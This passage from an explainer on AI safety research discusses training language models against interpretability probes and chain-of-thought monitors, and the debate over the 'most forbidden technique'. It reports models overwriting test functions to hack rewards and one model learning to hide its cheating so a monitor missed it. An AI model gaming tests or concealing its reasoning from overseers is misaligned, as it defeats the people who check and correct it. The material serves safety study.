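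A probe can also add a penalty to an outside reward. Wong and colleagues' programming environment, where Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the function that runs the tests, is well suited to comparing monitors in this role. In an early round of experiments, the model went from almost no hacking to hacking on about 79% of test problems when trained without a monitor. The researchers then either gave flagged solutions a penalty equal to the reward for a correct one or left them out of the training update. They ran each version three times.

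With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about zero. With a monitor that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, hacking averaged 15%, and one of the three runs ended up mostly hacking. When the model can't solve a problem, these errors give hacking a higher average reward than failing honestly. Let R be both the reward for passing and the size of the penalty, and let a be the monitor's accuracy. A hack earns R but is penalized with probability a, for an average of (1 − a)R. An honest failure earns nothing and is wrongly penalized with probability 1 − a, for an average of −(1 − a)R. Hacking is therefore better by 2(1 − a)R, which is 0.6 points when R = 3 and a = 0.9.

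The probe did better than this arithmetic predicts. It was only about 80% accurate during training, yet penalising the solutions it flagged eliminated hacking in all three runs. Its mistakes were probably not random. If it mostly erred by flagging solutions that were heading towards a hack, the penalty would have discouraged the early steps as well. A language model that judged the solutions did worse, and its accuracy at spotting hacks fell to about 50% during training. Leaving flagged solutions out was less reliable than penalising them, and hacking still emerged in one of the three probe runs that left them out.

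These experiments used the probe's score as a plain number, and hacks in this environment are blatant. A probe missed most of the hacks in Wong and colleagues' biography task, where cheating is harder to spot. The results support using probe penalties when hacks are easy to recognise and the model can solve the task honestly.

### The dispute over training on internals

In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that method (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). He calls breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique" because people use the inspection technique to find out when a model is misbehaving, and training against it teaches the model to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early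 writer on AI risk, made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor the chain of thought of a model that was fixing code and could cheat by editing the tests. At first the monitor caught nearly all the cheating. The researchers then trained the model to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. For a while it cheated less and solved more problems honestly. Later it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

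New probes still worked after most of the experiments on hidden states described above, which is the best reply to Mowshowitz. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results as evidence against a categorical ban. But those researchers could tell which training runs had gone wrong because they could measure harmfulness and honesty separately. A developer who relies on a probe because no other measure exists would not have that check.

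Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researchers should study training on internal signals, though he did not endorse using it on the most advanced models. Some goals are easier to specify with internal signals, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because it believes it is being tested. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for hidden states. He also doubts that current tools are trustworthy enough to serve as a final test of a model's safety. If they aren't, less is lost if training makes them less reliable.

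Critics answer that research makes adoption more likely, and that companies might then use up their best independent test to improve their products. Nanda thought this unlikely to happen soon because changing leading companies' training systems is so laborious. Others replied that adding a probe's score to a reward would take an engineer a few days, and he partly conceded the point.

In the experiments above, probes could still read the models after training in which the probe was regularly retrained. Nanda had suspected that retraining the probe would be more dangerous than freezing it, since it might produce models that no probe can read. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, though, and were not trained for as long or as hard as a leading commercial model.

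Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about today's language models but defends a different design, modelled on the human brain. People can feel bad just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must in some sense read beliefs. He argues that this doesn't corrupt the beliefs because the brain updates them by whether they predict events and uses reward only to update desires. An AI with the same separation could receive rewards based on its beliefs without any direct pressure to disguise them.

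Byrnes himself pointed out a weakness in a note he added on 13 February 2026. The system may already have one deceptive plan that sets off the alarm and another that doesn't. If it happens to try the second, the reward will strengthen that plan, even though nothing has altered the system's beliefs. The CountDown collapse happened in much the same way, since rewarding a probe's score was enough to make misleading outputs more common. Language models also lack separate parts for beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown how to add them without losing performance.

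The three positions are closer than they sound. Nanda notes that training tends to take the easiest path, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the intended behaviour is to learn. Mowshowitz's rule is the safe choice for anyone who can't tell whether fooling the probe or learning the behaviour is easier, which currently includes most people who would want to train on an honesty probe.

### Keeping a monitor held out

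A developer who accepts the rule can still break it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases in which Anthropic's training exposed a model's chain of thought to the system that scored it. In the largest case, an error affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error exposed the chain of thought in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of training. Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether to avoid such exposure for the earlier Opus 4. Anthropic reported the incidents itself.

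These accidental exposures don't prove that the models learned to hide anything. One of the Redwood researchers guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that the accidents are not the main cause. Training on a model's answers can also shape its reasoning, because the model may not separate the two sharply. Training could similarly change the signal that a probe measures, even if nobody has trained against the probe.

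Accidents of this size are easy to catch if someone looks for them. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the scoring system receives. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. If only 1 in 10,000 has it, the chance is about 1%. To catch rare faults, a developer can automatically change only the reasoning text and check whether the reward changes. An equivalent test for a probe would change its recorded scores and check that the reward stays the same.

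A monitor can also become less reliable when developers use its alarms to make decisions, even if the alarms are never part of the reward. Baker and colleagues note that they used alarms to decide which faults in the training environment to fix, so any hack the monitor missed stayed in place. Likewise, a developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms may pick the version on which the probe is least accurate.

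Even a filter on finished outputs changes what the monitor can find afterwards. If half of all outputs are hacks, and a monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest outputs, discarding everything it flags cuts the share of hacks from 50% to about 5%. That is worth doing, but the monitor missed every hack that remains, so running it again would find none of them. To learn how many are left, the developer would need a second monitor that misses different hacks, and would have to keep its results out of both the filter and the training.
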